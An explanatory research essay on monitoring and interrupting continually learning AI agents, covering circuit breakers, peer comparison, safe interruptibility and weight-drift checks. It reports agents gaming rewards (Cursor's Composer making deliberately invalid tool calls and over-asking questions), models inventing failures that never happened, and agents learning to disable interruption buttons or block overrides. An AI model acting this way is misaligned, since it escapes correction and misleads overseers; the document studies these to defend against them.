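Here m is the median of the healthy neighbours' mean shortfalls and p₂₅ is their 25th percentile, so the denominator measures how much healthy agents normally differ. When z reaches 1.2, the system puts the agent on watch and sends all of its outputs to two reviewers. If z is 2 or more twice in a row, the system isolates the agent from ordinary work. After ten further tasks, the agent becomes eligible for a trial task, much like a breaker's half-open state.

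Suppose the shop runs six refund agents and one has recently scored 0.35 below its neighbours. If m is 0.02 and p₂₅ is −0.05, they differ by 0.07. This is below the minimum of 0.10, so the divisor is 0.10 and z = 0.33/0.10 = 3.3. A second reading like this would isolate the agent.

Chen and colleagues tested MeshHeal by replacing the model behind two of six agents, which had about 120 billion parameters, with one that had 1 billion. On mathematics problems, MeshHeal isolated the two agents after 8.0 and 12.4 tasks on average. It kept them isolated until they had the old model back, and they returned to normal work about 45 tasks later. Across three benchmarks, the network answered 83.9% of questions correctly while two agents were degraded, against 80.7% for the best alternative, and it used less than half as many tokens. With another pair of models, comparing agents with their peers kept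 MeshHeal's detector from isolating any of the four healthy agents, while a detector with a fixed score threshold isolated all four along with the degraded ones.

The results are good, but the main fault was easy to spot. In an audit of the reviews, healthy agents averaged 0.89 and degraded ones 0.08. A test with a milder swap also identified both degraded agents, but neither swap mimics an agent getting slightly worse with every update.

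The more serious limitation for online learning is that peer comparison judges each agent against its neighbours. If all six refund agents load the same new parameters every hour, they become overgenerous together, and none of them falls behind the others. They may also approve each other's mistakes when they act as reviewers. Bai and colleagues found similar insecure code across different frameworks, possibly because the frameworks shared a model and prompts. Peer comparison should work better if each agent learns separately, or if some of the peers don't learn at all.

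### When learning changes the signal

Online learning can change the share of failures that a signal catches, which we have treated as fixed so far. The clearest evidence comes from Jackson and colleagues' March 2026 account of how Cursor trains its coding model Composer live.

Each training cycle takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version of the model, turns users' responses into rewards, and adjusts all of the model's weights. It then tests the new version for significant regressions and releases it if the results are good. Because the cycle is short, the training data comes from the version Cursor is updating or a nearly identical one. In a live comparison, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. These figures,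 which are Cursor's own, suggest a modest but real improvement.

During this training, Composer found two ways to avoid bad rewards. One was to make a deliberately invalid tool call on tasks where it was likely to fail. Composer has to call tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls, so these failures never counted against Composer. Cursor fixed this by including invalid calls as negative examples.

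The second trick was harder to recognise. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, and the reward couldn't penalise code that Composer didn't write. Composer therefore learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Asking is often right, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too much, so the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function.

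A learner can change its failure signal without failing less. A breaker that counted negative rewards would have recorded both tricks as improvements. One that counted invalid tool calls would have caught the first but not the second, because a clarifying question is a valid response.

The refund agent could do something similar. Suppose it fails on 20% of requests and the signal catches every failure, but the agent learns to answer half of the requests it would have failed with a request for more information. The observed failure rate drops to 10%, and the average delay before a trip rises from 155 actions to 1,110. None of these customers has received the right answer. This can happen even if the agent has no information about the breaker, because the reward and the breaker often depend on the same events. (Learning from the suspensions themselves is a further problem.)

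Jackson and colleagues argue that live training also makes such tricks easier to discover. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Real users want their work done and respond badly when it isn't, so each attempt to cheat is in effect a bug report. Jackson and colleagues also argue that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model.

This point is fair for coding, where users soon find out whether a program works. But it depends on the affected people noticing the problem and having a reason to object, and the refund agent's happiest customers have no such reason. In Cursor's second case, the editing rate, which was outside the reward, revealed a problem that the reward did not. The shop could similarly monitor its grant rate and total payouts alongside its error count.

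### Failures that never happened

An operator who finds too many blind spots may want a language model to write new checks automatically. *Phantom Guardrails* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that models can choose safeguards against failures that never happened. The researchers gave models the records of a simple board game and asked them to choose safeguards that would remove failures. One safeguard blocked a type of illegal move that never occurred in the main test. The models enabled it in all 60 runs when the researchers inserted real examples of the move, and never when every move was legal and there was no noticeable pattern. But when the legal moves happened to repeat a square, they enabled it in 15 of 60 runs and cited violations that didn't exist.

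Models invented failures only when the pattern resembled a familiar rule, the prompt left open whether there were unstated rules, and the instructions presupposed that failures had occurred. Removing any one of these conditions reduced the number of invented failures to zero. One model accounted for 11 of the 15 cases.

The unnecessary safeguard appeared even with neutral instructions, in a repeated process that could add safeguards but not remove them. It was present in 1 of 60 trials after the first round and in 11 after the fourth. It did no measurable harm in the game, so a rule that accepted any change that didn't lower the score did not reject it. The problem disappeared when the researchers accepted a safeguard only if the model could cite a real failure that the safeguard prevented. With this requirement, the process still adopted the useful safeguards in every trial.

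An invented check would do more damage if it fed a circuit breaker. Suppose a model reviews the refund agent's records, notices several refunds to the same address, and adds a fraud check for this pattern, but the address is a large block of flats. Three legitimate refunds in a row to that building could then trip the breaker and suspend an agent that has done nothing wrong. The shop should require at least one confirmed failure before the breaker counts a new signal.

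### Tripping the breaker from outside

A breaker also gives some control over the agent to anyone who can trigger the failures it counts. With a threshold of three, an outsider who causes three counted errors in a row can suspend the refund agent for every customer, and can repeat this after each cooldown. This can happen even if the agent's parameters are good, and the staff who take over may face more requests than they can handle.

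Customers can trigger some signals more easily than others. They control their own complaints completely and can often cause input errors, but they have much less influence over a comparison between the shop's payment records and its returns policy. The operator can count each customer's failures separately, or require failures from several customers before suspending the whole agent. This makes it harder to trip the breaker deliberately, but delays the response to a real fault that first affects only one customer.

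## How being suspended changes what an agent learns

When the breaker suspends the refund agent partway through a request, the learning loop can either store the record of that request with a reward of 0, because no customer pressed thumbs-up, or leave it out of the training data. Most training methods compare each reward with an average, so a stored 0 makes the agent less likely to repeat whatever it was doing when the breaker tripped, even if a payment outage caused the trip. If the loop leaves the record out, the agent learns only from requests it finished.

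These effects grow with the number of suspensions. An agent that trips the breaker several times a day can learn a lot from being suspended, but one that trips it every few months learns almost nothing.

### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down outside and carry it in, so the robot earns nothing. These shutdowns give the robot a reason to stay indoors, even though the owner still wants the outdoor work done. Orseau and Armstrong want a learner that neither avoids nor seeks such interruptions.

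They treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own policy. Let π(a | h) be the probability that the learned policy picks action a after history h, and let πᴵᴺᵀ be the policy the agent follows while interrupted, such as standing still. I(h) is the probability that the history calls for an interruption, and θ is the probability that the agent then obeys. The agent picks action a with probability

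θ I(h) πᴵᴺᵀ(a | h) + (1 − θ I(h)) π(a | h)

An agent is safely interruptible if θ, the probability that a triggered interruption takes effect, can rise towards 1 in a way that still lets the agent's learned policy π become as good as the best policy in a world without interruptions. This must hold for any choice of I, which determines when interruptions are triggered, and πᴵᴺᵀ, the policy the agent follows while interrupted. Such an agent obeys interruptions but learns to act as if there would never be another one.

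Suppose a robot can take a short route worth 10 or a long route worth 7. Halfway along the short route is a gate, where the robot can go on and earn 10 or stop and earn 0. Half the time, an operator makes it stop. Two classic learning algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each step they move one estimate towards a target:

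- Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′), taking the best action a′ available in the next situation s′
- Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

Here r is the reward for the step, and γ discounts later rewards. In this example, γ is 1 and the walk to the gate earns nothing. Both algorithms learn that continuing is worth 10 and stopping is worth 0. Q-learning uses the higher value, so it values the short route at 10. Sarsa averages over what happened at the gate, which gives 5. The Q-learner therefore takes the short route, while the Sarsa learner takes the long one, where nobody stops it. A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible. Its target has to use an action drawn from the agent's own policy, even when the operator forced a different one.

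Because the Q-learner is indifferent to the interruptions, it earns less than the Sarsa learner while they continue, averaging 5 per trip instead of 7. An operator who wants to keep control without changing the robot's preferences may well accept that loss.

The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, along with bounded rewards and learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace. The agent must also try every action in every situation infinitely often, while its own policy settles on the best-looking action. Constant interruptions could prevent this exploration, so the agent sometimes has to ignore one. One schedule that satisfies the proof has the agent obey a call to stop with probability θ = 1 − c/log t after t steps, with c between 0 and 1. At c = 1, the agent ignores about 14% of calls at step 1,000, which the refund agent would reach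 after one day, and about 7% at step 1,000,000, which it would reach after nearly three years.

A smaller c lowers these shares, but operators want a breaker that the agent can never ignore. If the breaker always works, the proof no longer guarantees enough exploration. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether methods that adjust a policy directly can be made safely interruptible. The refund agent's gradient step is such a method, as is most reinforcement learning for language models.

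### Testing whether agents avoid interruption

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test of safe interruptibility. An agent crosses a grid to a goal worth 50 points and loses a point per step. One tile on the way has a 50% chance of freezing it until the episode ends at step 100. A button disables the freezing, but pressing it lengthens the route from 8 steps to 12. Without the button, the agent scores 42 or −100, an average of −29, and with the button it always scores 38. Maximizing reward therefore means pressing the button, which a safely interruptible agent wouldn't do.

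Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms for a million steps each. A2C, which learns from the policy it follows, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, was indifferent to interruptions, as the theory predicts, but only after the code was changed so that when the interruption replaced the agent's move "left" with "up", Rainbow learned from "up". The shop could easily make a similar mistake if staff handle a request during a suspension and the log credits their decision to the agent, which would then learn from a choice it didn't make.

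Later versions of the test use language models. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four models a text version without training them or explaining the goal. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored close to the maximum for accepting interruption, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the freezing tile for an item to collect. Once frozen, it concluded that it had picked the item up. A good score therefore doesn't show that an agent will accept suspension when it understands what suspension is. Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models with reinforcement learning, but on other grids, so their results don't show how training changes the response to interruption.

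In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026), models learned by rewriting their own instructions between rounds. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 learned from reward alone, it kept taking the route through the button. When it also received a one-bit warning after each dangerous step, it learned to avoid the button in all three repetitions. The warnings still worked when half of the harmless steps triggered false ones. Results for Gemini 3 Flash were much less consistent. The warnings came from a near-ideal monitor that always detected when the agent pressed the button, and a real operator may not have such a monitor.

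When several agents learn together, one can also learn to keep people from interrupting another. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes control and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to when Bob's car is too close behind. Bob's car learns to tailgate, and Adam stops braking even though his override still works.

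El Mhamdi and colleagues require that interruptions neither prevent exploration nor change what an agent learns from a given situation and action. Q-learners that observe every agent's actions meet this requirement, but those that observe only their own do not. Suppose two agents earn a point for both choosing 0 or both choosing 1. If an operator keeps forcing one of them to choose 1, the other learns that choosing 0 rarely earns a point. The remedy is to tell all the agents about every interruption and remove the interrupted steps from their training data.

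### When the agent's own failures trip the breaker

A breaker trips because of what the agent did, whereas the rain in the warehouse robot example is unrelated to how well the robot works. The theory allows a breaker to count past failures, because the interruption function I can depend on history. The difficulty is that Orseau and Armstrong assume the operator has already "designed a correct reward function". If so, every failure lowers the reward by the right amount, and the agent loses nothing by ignoring the suspension. But operators install breakers partly because they don't fully trust the reward. Suppose the refund agent's short route means paying without checking the order, and half of those payments are errors that trip the breaker. An agent that values this route at 10 is overvaluing it.

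Removing suspended episodes from the training data can make a harmful action look worthwhile to the agent. The proof by El Mhamdi and colleagues requires that interruptions not depend on the outcome of the action. Their appendix shows that if only one outcome causes interruptions and training omits those steps, the agent learns that the outcome never happens. For example, suppose an action earns a reward of 1 in 80% of cases and −5 in the other 20%. Its average reward is −0.2, so doing nothing is better, but if the failures are removed from the training data, the average appears to be 1.

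This bias grows as the agent fails more often. Suppose the loop discards the three failures that trigger each trip. At a failure rate of 20%, there are 31 failures per trip on average, so the agent loses about 10% of its bad examples. At 90%, there are only 3.3 failures per trip, so it loses about 90% of them when it most needs correction. A model can also learn to produce the kind of failure that training ignores, as happened with Cursor's discarded tool calls.

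An alternative is to penalize suspension. If one detected failure is enough to trip the breaker, the average penalty per action is p × d × c, where p is the failure rate, d is the share of failures the signal detects and c is the penalty for a suspension. Halving d reduces the average penalty as much as halving p does, and hiding failures may be easier than avoiding them. If the breaker instead trips after three consecutive failures, an agent that can keep track of its recent failures could avoid the penalty altogether by doing an easy task after two failures in a row, since a success resets the count.

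### Truncated runs in language-model training

Developers of language models face a similar dilemma when a response reaches the length limit and the training system cuts it off before the final answer. They can score it as a failure or mask it, which means excluding it from the update. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system, found that the penalty adds noise, because it can punish sound reasoning for being long. Masking made training more stable. A third option is a gradual penalty, for which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this formula:

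r ← r − λ max(0, (L − L_safe)/(L_max − L_safe))

L is the length of the response, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If the safe length is 8,000 tokens, the maximum is 10,000 and λ is 1, a 9,000-token response loses half a point.

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) shows both sides of the dilemma. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one form of masking increased the share of truncated responses and lowered overall accuracy, even though accuracy on finished responses kept rising. Scoring truncated responses as failures made the model write shorter ones, but accuracy on finished responses fell sharply at first. The report explains this with an identity for each problem:

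average reward = P(response finishes) × accuracy of finished responses

Training can raise reward by making an agent finish more often or do better work when it finishes, and in the Skywork team's training the first improved faster. A breaker should have a similar effect if a suspended task earns 0, because an agent can then raise its reward by being suspended less often, without doing better work. The Skywork team chose to penalize unfinished responses because the penalty didn't hold back later improvement.

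Other teams reached different conclusions. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found that masking truncated responses helped in the early stages of training, but penalizing them worked better in the last stage, which had a limit of 32,000 tokens. *Part I* (2025) found that masking helped on short and medium-length reasoning but did little for long reasoning. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) masked truncated responses only if they were neither wrong nor repetitive, which made training more stable than masking all or none of them.

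Training runs for agents often use masking. *DeepSWE-Preview*, a coding agent, masks runs that reach the context limit, the step limit or 20 minutes. NVIDIA's *SWE-RL (Stages 2.1–2.2)*, a recipe for training coding agents, also filters out overlong runs. *Training Multi-Image Vision Agents via End2End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) masks runs with too many rounds to avoid discouraging the model from exploring at length. This makes sense when the only fault is length, but an operator who reused the setting for a safety breaker would remove the agent's worst runs from its training. These experiments show how the choice affects learning, but none involved a safety suspension, so they don't show which choice is safest.

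### What to do with a suspended episode

The best default is probably to keep the failed actions in the training data with their own rewards and leave out the suspension. The agent then learns from what it did and gains nothing extra by avoiding the breaker. But this works only if the reward reflects the failure. Suppose a shop's agent gives an overgenerous refund that gets a thumbs-up and then trips a fraud check. Training on that score would reinforce the mistake, so the shop has to correct the score before the next update.

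Operators can also treat outages and agent errors differently. Epoch AI describes such a rule for a coding benchmark, where an agent's timeout counts as a failure but an infrastructure error doesn't count. Under this rule, an agent that is still learning isn't penalized for a broken payment service, but it is rewarded for making its own failures look like outages. The operator therefore needs to determine the cause from evidence the agent can't influence.

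Yudkowsky's *Interruptibility* summarizes the theoretical approach as updating the agent as if it had received exactly the reward it expected. In the two-route example, an interrupted trip leaves the estimate for the short route unchanged, and the finished trips bring it to 10. But if the agent overestimates the reward from a bad action, the interruption doesn't correct the estimate. Riedl and Harrison, in *Enter the Matrix* (2017), propose moving the interrupted agent into a simulation, where it keeps earning reward. They argue that switching learning off may not be enough, because an interruption that ends the trial still limits the total reward. The shop would need simulated customers realistic enough to learn from, because a poor simulation could teach the agent new mistakes while it is suspended.

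### How traders behave near a trading halt

Evidence from stock exchanges suggests that people change their behaviour before a breaker trips. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) modelled a market where falling prices trigger a halt. As the price approaches the threshold, it swings more sharply, which makes a halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect, and the researchers' market data support the model. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* traces the effect to investors who anticipate the halt, and finds that the effect is weaker when the trigger is based on volatility instead of price.

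China introduced a stock-market circuit breaker at the start of January 2016. According to BOFIT (2016), a research institute of the Bank of Finland, a 5% move in the CSI 300 share index paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. The market closed early on 4 and 7 January. SHINE's *Circuit breaker may have exacerbated market's plunge* (2016) reports that on 7 January the pause began at 9:42 and the market closed at around 10:00, so traders had only a few minutes between the two halts.

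The regulator suspended the breaker that evening. Its spokesman said the breaker hadn't been the main cause of the slump but had done more harm than good, according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016). Analysts said the thresholds were too low and too close together. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts delayed price discovery and added to volatility. Economists still disagree about whether there was a magnet effect in China, and there is little data because the breaker lasted only four trading days.

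A learning agent is only partly like a trader. Traders know the threshold, watch the price and have a reason to sell before a halt stops them. The refund agent may never see its failure count, and would have to learn about the breaker from repeated trips. Nervous traders also push the price towards the threshold, whereas an agent that loses reward for each suspension can learn to stay below it. In both cases the breaker changes the behaviour it measures, so an operator can't reliably predict the trip rate from data collected before installing it.

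Several agents sharing one breaker would resemble a market more closely. If each agent earns reward for finished tasks and can see the shared count, each gains by rushing through risky tasks before the others trip the breaker. Hiding the count would weaken this incentive, but if the breaker trips often, the agents could still learn to recognize when a suspension is near.

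## What weight drift measures and what it misses

A drift check can run before the new parameters handle any requests, whereas a circuit breaker trips only after failures. But the shop cares about how the agent handles refunds, and the distance between two sets of weights is a poor guide to how differently they will behave.

### Distances between weights

Let θ be the current parameters and θ₀ the reference copy. The simplest measure is the Euclidean distance, which adds up the squared change in every parameter and takes the square root:

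‖θ − θ₀‖ = √( Σᵢ (θᵢ − θ₀,ᵢ)² )

A distance of 5 may be tiny for a network with billions of weights and enormous for an agent with ten. Relative distance corrects for this by dividing by the size of the reference:

‖θ − θ₀‖ / ‖θ₀‖

Relative distance is unreliable when the reference is close to zero. The one-parameter refund agent starts at θ = 0, so its relative distance is undefined. LoRA adapters have the same problem because they normally start by adding exactly zero to the model. For an adapter, it makes more sense to divide the distance by the size of the frozen weights it modifies.

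Per-layer distance applies the same ratio to each layer separately. Suppose one layer accounts for 1% of the network's sum of squared weights, and a faulty update doubles every weight in it. The relative distance is 100% for that layer but only 10% for the whole network.

All of these measures treat every parameter as equally important. Fisher-weighted distance gives more weight to parameters that strongly affect the output:

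√( Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ₀,ᵢ)² ), where Fᵢ is the average of (∂ log π₀(y | x) / ∂θᵢ)²

Here π₀(y | x) is the probability that the reference agent gives output y for input x, and the average is over sample inputs and the agent's own outputs. For the refund agent, F = p(1 − p), where p is the grant rate. The agent's first day of learning moved θ by about 1.9 and raised the grant rate from 50% to 87%. If it had started at θ = 4, the same move would have raised the rate from 98.2% to 99.7%. The Euclidean distance is 1.9 in both cases, but the Fisher-weighted distance is 0.95 when the agent starts at 50% and 0.25 when it starts at 98.2%.

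### Comparing outputs and activations

The alternative is to run both versions of the agent on a fixed set of probe inputs and compare the results. The usual measure for outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over the probe inputs x:

KL = average over x of Σ_y π₀(y | x) log( π₀(y | x) / π(y | x) )

The KL divergence is zero when the current agent π gives every output the same probability as the reference. For the refund agent, moving from 50% to 87% gives 0.40, and moving from 98.2% to 99.7% gives 0.02. A language model has too many possible responses to sum over, so operators estimate the sum from sampled responses.

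Average KL divergence on a probe set is the only one of these measures that compares behaviour directly, but it covers only the probe inputs, and the average can hide a serious change. Suppose a probe set of 100 requests includes one example of a type of fraudulent claim, and the agent's probability of granting that claim rises from 1% to 99%. If nothing else changes, the average KL divergence is 0.045. It would be nearly the same if the probability of granting every request fell from 50% to about 35%.

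Between the weights and the outputs are the activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, measures their relative change as ‖H − H₀‖ / ‖H₀‖, where H and H₀ hold the current and reference activations, with one row for each probe input. Another common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how the two models arrange the same inputs relative to each other. In its linear form, with each column of H and H₀ shifted to average zero, it is

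CKA = ‖H₀ᵀH‖² / ( ‖H₀ᵀH₀‖ · ‖HᵀH‖ )

CKA ranges from 0 to 1, and 1 means the activations have the same arrangement apart from rotation and overall scale. Wu points out that rotation and scaling can both change the output if the last layer stays fixed. For example, reversing the sign of every activation leaves CKA at 1. If the refund agent's final layer multiplied an activation by a fixed weight to get θ, the reversal would turn an 87% grant rate into 13%.

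| Measure | What it needs | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, relative or per-layer distance | The reference weights | Any change in the weights |
| Fisher-weighted distance | The reference weights, plus gradients on sample inputs | Changes in weights that affected the output at the reference |
| KL divergence | Probe inputs and the reference model's outputs | Changed behaviour on the probe inputs |
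| Activation change or CKA | Probe inputs, access to the network's internals and the reference activations | Changed internal processing of the probe inputs |

For a model with 8 billion weights, computing Euclidean distance takes about 24 billion arithmetic operations, roughly what the model needs to process one or two tokens. A KL check on 200 probe conversations of 300 tokens each processes 60,000 tokens, which takes about 40,000 times as much arithmetic. That is still practical for an agent that updates once an hour, but people also have to spend time choosing and maintaining good probes.

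### The link between weight distance and output change

A small enough weight distance does guarantee a small change in output. For a single layer that multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W, changing the weights by ΔW changes the output by

‖(W + ΔW)x − Wx‖ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ · ‖x‖

So if the inputs have limited size, a limit on the distance also limits the output change.

In a deep network, later layers can amplify a change made by an earlier one. A layer's Lipschitz constant L is the most by which it can multiply a difference between two inputs. Wu proves that the change in the final activations is at most

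Σₗ (Lₗ₊₁ · Lₗ₊₂ · … · L_N) · sₗ

for a network with N layers, where sₗ is the change that layer l's new weights would cause if its input had stayed the same. Each sₗ is limited by that layer's weight distance, as in the single-layer case.

Because the bound multiplies the Lipschitz constants of the layers, it grows quickly with depth. If a network has 48 layers and each has a Lipschitz constant of 1.5, the bound allows a change in the first layer to grow by a factor of about 190 million by the last. An operator who relied on this bound would have to set a drift limit so low that the agent could hardly learn.

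The bound greatly overstates how much real networks amplify changes, because it assumes that every layer receives the change in the direction that layer amplifies most. Changes from different layers can also cancel out. In one model that Wu trained, the relative change in activations on mathematics problems was 139% at layer 36 but about 100% at layer 48. The bound is therefore correct but of little practical use for a deep network.

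### Two small examples

A network's weights can change substantially without changing its behaviour. For example, the network f(x) = w₂·max(0, w₁·x) has two weights. With (w₁, w₂) = (1, 1), it returns x for positive inputs and 0 for all others. With (10, 0.1), it does exactly the same, because the decrease in the second weight cancels the increase in the first. The distance between these settings is √(9² + 0.9²), or about 9.

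A LoRA adapter stores its change to the model as the product of two smaller matrices, B and A. Multiplying A by 10 and dividing B by 10 changes the stored numbers a lot but leaves the product the same. A drift check on an adapter should therefore compare the products, not the separate matrices.

An alarm in the two-weight example would still have some use for an agent that keeps learning. The effect of a gradient step on the output is roughly proportional to w₁² + w₂², which is 2 at the first setting and 100.01 at the second. The two networks behave identically now, but the next update at the same learning rate could change the second one's output about 50 times as much.

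The opposite case, where a small weight change alters many decisions, is worse for safety. Suppose the shop's agent waives the return fee when w·x is at least 1, where x is the order's value in hundreds of dollars. At w = 0.50, it waives the fee for orders of $200 or more. If learning moves w to 0.51, the cutoff drops to about $196. If the shop's most popular product costs $199, the agent now waives the fee whenever a customer returns it.

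The second move, the harmful one, is about 900 times shorter than the first. A drift alarm too insensitive to detect it would still allow dozens more like it, and one sensitive enough to detect it would go off at nearly every weight change.

The Lipschitz bound holds here, since w·x changes by only about 0.02 for these orders. But a decision depends on which side of a cutoff the score falls. Wu works out the same relationship for language models, where a small change in activations can alter the model's choice of token only if the preferred token's lead is narrow enough. The safe amount of drift therefore depends on how many of the agent's decisions have narrow margins, which weight distance doesn't measure.

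### Whether limiting the weights is enough

Some researchers argue that weight limits fail for a further reason. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, consider one layer with weights W and input activations h. If fine-tuning changes these by ΔW and Δh, the change in the layer's output is approximately

Δy ≈ f′(W₀h₀) ⊙ (W₀Δh + ΔW h₀)

where f is the layer's activation function and ⊙ multiplies the entries one by one. Even if ΔW is close to zero, they argue, a large Δh can still change the output, so limiting the weights alone is insufficient.

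This is true of a single layer, but the derivation treats Δh and ΔW as independent, and in a network, Δh for a given input can only come from weight changes in earlier layers. If the input and the first layer's weights are unchanged, the first layer's output is too. The second layer then receives the same activations as before, so if its weights are also unchanged, its output is the same. This repeats through the network, so with identical inputs and all weights fixed, Δh is zero everywhere.

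A weaker version of the claim holds. If a limit covers only some layers, changes elsewhere can still alter those layers' inputs. One model in Wu's experiments learned only by changing a lookup table near its input, while all its other weights stayed frozen. On mathematics problems, the output of the main processing block in its last layer still changed by 74.5%, even though a per-layer distance would have been zero for that block. Small changes in every layer can also add up to a large change in activations, as the Lipschitz bound allows. And an agent's activations can change because its input has changed, for instance when it rereads notes it has rewritten.

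Peng and colleagues use the argument to design a training method with two constraints. One blocks weight changes in directions that would alter certain layers' outputs on a set of harmful prompts. The other penalizes changes in internal features linked to refusal. After ordinary fine-tuning on three harmless tasks, Llama-2-7B gave unsafe answers to 52.5% of malicious prompts on average. With both constraints, the figure was 10.8%, compared with 18.9% for the best competing method.

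They also tested each constraint alone. The weight constraint still beat most of the competing methods, but combining it with the activation constraint worked best. The weight constraint restricts the direction of a change, not its size, so its success provides little support for a check that measures only distance. Even with both constraints, the share of unsafe answers rose from 35% to 68% as the learning rate increased to 0.0001.

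### Guard models that lost their judgement

The clearest evidence that drift can fail to match changes in behaviour comes from *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, a paper by Hossain, Puppala and colleagues at a 2026 AAAI symposium. They studied guard models, which screen requests before they reach an agent. They fine-tuned three of these models on 2,000 ordinary instructions with no deliberately harmful content, then tested each on 20 harmful prompts.

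The drift measure is the average distance the final layer's activations moved on a set of harmful and harmless probe prompts. It counts only movement along the 32 directions chosen to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts in the original model.

| Guard model | Refusals before | Refusals after | Activation drift | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 85% | 0% | 48.64 | 0.00 |
| LlamaGuard | 5% | 15% | 45.99 | 0.83 |
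| WildGuard | 35% | 5% | 17.21 | 0.83 |

WildGuard had the lowest drift of the three but lost most of its refusals. LlamaGuard drifted more than twice as far and refused slightly more often. An operator who ranked the models by drift would have considered WildGuard the safest.

The study measured drift in activations, though, so its results don't show how far the weights moved. Activations also differ in scale between models, so a drift of 17 in one isn't necessarily smaller than a drift of 46 in another. The study used only 20 prompts, on which WildGuard went from seven refusals to one and LlamaGuard from one to three. The researchers identified refusals by keywords, which seems a poor way to score models whose job is to classify requests. LlamaGuard's score of 5% before any fine-tuning suggests that this method missed many correct verdicts.

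Comparing drift within a single model avoids the problem of scale. Hossain and colleagues also trained each model with a penalty on changes in the directions that matter most for safety. For WildGuard, drift was 17.17 with the penalty and 17.21 without it, but the model refused four of the 20 prompts instead of one. For Granite Guardian, the penalty reduced drift by only 37%, yet refusals recovered to 75% and CKA to 0.98.

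Hossain and colleagues conclude that operators should monitor CKA and the separation between harmful and harmless prompts instead of drift. The results for Granite Guardian support this, but those for the other two models don't. CKA was 0.83 for both, although refusals fell in one and rose in the other. WildGuard's separation score rose slightly even though its refusals fell.

Granite Guardian was also the easiest failure to notice. After fine-tuning, none of its answers to the test prompts was a clear refusal or harmful help, and the researchers describe the output as incoherent. Almost any measure, or a person reading a few answers, would have caught it.

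### Drift as a predictor of forgetting

Larger experiments have compared drift measures by how well they predict forgetting, the loss of old abilities while a model learns something new. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small network on images of digits and clothing. They then trained it further on digits alone, with many different settings, and measured how much worse it became at recognizing clothing.

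A curve fitted to KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). R² was only 0.58 for Fisher-weighted distance, 0.55 for Euclidean change in activations, and 0.34 for the sum of absolute weight changes. Some networks forgot little after large weight changes, and others forgot a lot after small ones.

The KL divergence here was measured on the new task, so an operator could predict the damage to old abilities without old data. In language models with about 3 billion parameters, the R² for KL divergence was lower, at 0.71. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting across several models, methods and datasets. A linear fit would therefore explain only about 27% of the variation in forgetting, and in some cases a model with a larger KL divergence forgot less. KL divergence is probably the better measure, but an operator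 can't rely on it to estimate how much the agent has forgotten.

Shenfeld and colleagues also found a problem with counting how many weights have changed. Models often store weights in a 16-bit format that rounds away very small updates, so most weights can appear unchanged. When the researchers repeated the training in a 32-bit format, the models performed identically but the updates were no longer sparse, which showed that the count had depended on the number format rather than on what the model had learned.

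Their main result, which is encouraging for online learning, is that reinforcement learning changed outputs less than training on fixed example answers did, and caused less forgetting for the same improvement on the new task. They prove that, in a simplified setting with rewards of 0 or 1, reinforcement learning leads to the policy closest in KL divergence to the starting one among all policies that always earn the reward.

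But if the reward is wrong, the closest such policy can still be bad. The refund agent earns its reward only when it grants a refund, so the only policy that always earns the reward is to grant every request. Forgetting also differs from unsafe behaviour, because an agent can keep all of its old abilities and still use them to pay fraudsters.

The operator's choice of test inputs matters as much as their choice of measure. Wu taught a large language model word forms in seven languages, one after another, using three methods. The first changed only the lookup table, the second trained a new adapter for each language and merged it into the model, and the third kept training a single adapter. The training did not include mathematics, on which the model's accuracy was 55.5% at the start.

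| Method | Activation drift on mathematics | Final accuracy on mathematics | Average rise in loss on languages learned earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table only | 26% | 53.1% | 0.305 |
| New adapter each time, merged | 64% | 73.4% | 0.157 |
| Single adapter | 97% | 25.0% | 0.300 |

Two of the models drifted a long way on mathematics, but one became much better at it and the other much worse. Much of the change in performance came from the form of the answers. The scoring program couldn't read the final answer to 56 of the 128 problems at the start, 33 with merged adapters, and 96 with the single adapter. An unreadable answer is still a failure for a customer or a downstream program, but an operator can't tell from the amount of drift whether answers became more or less readable.

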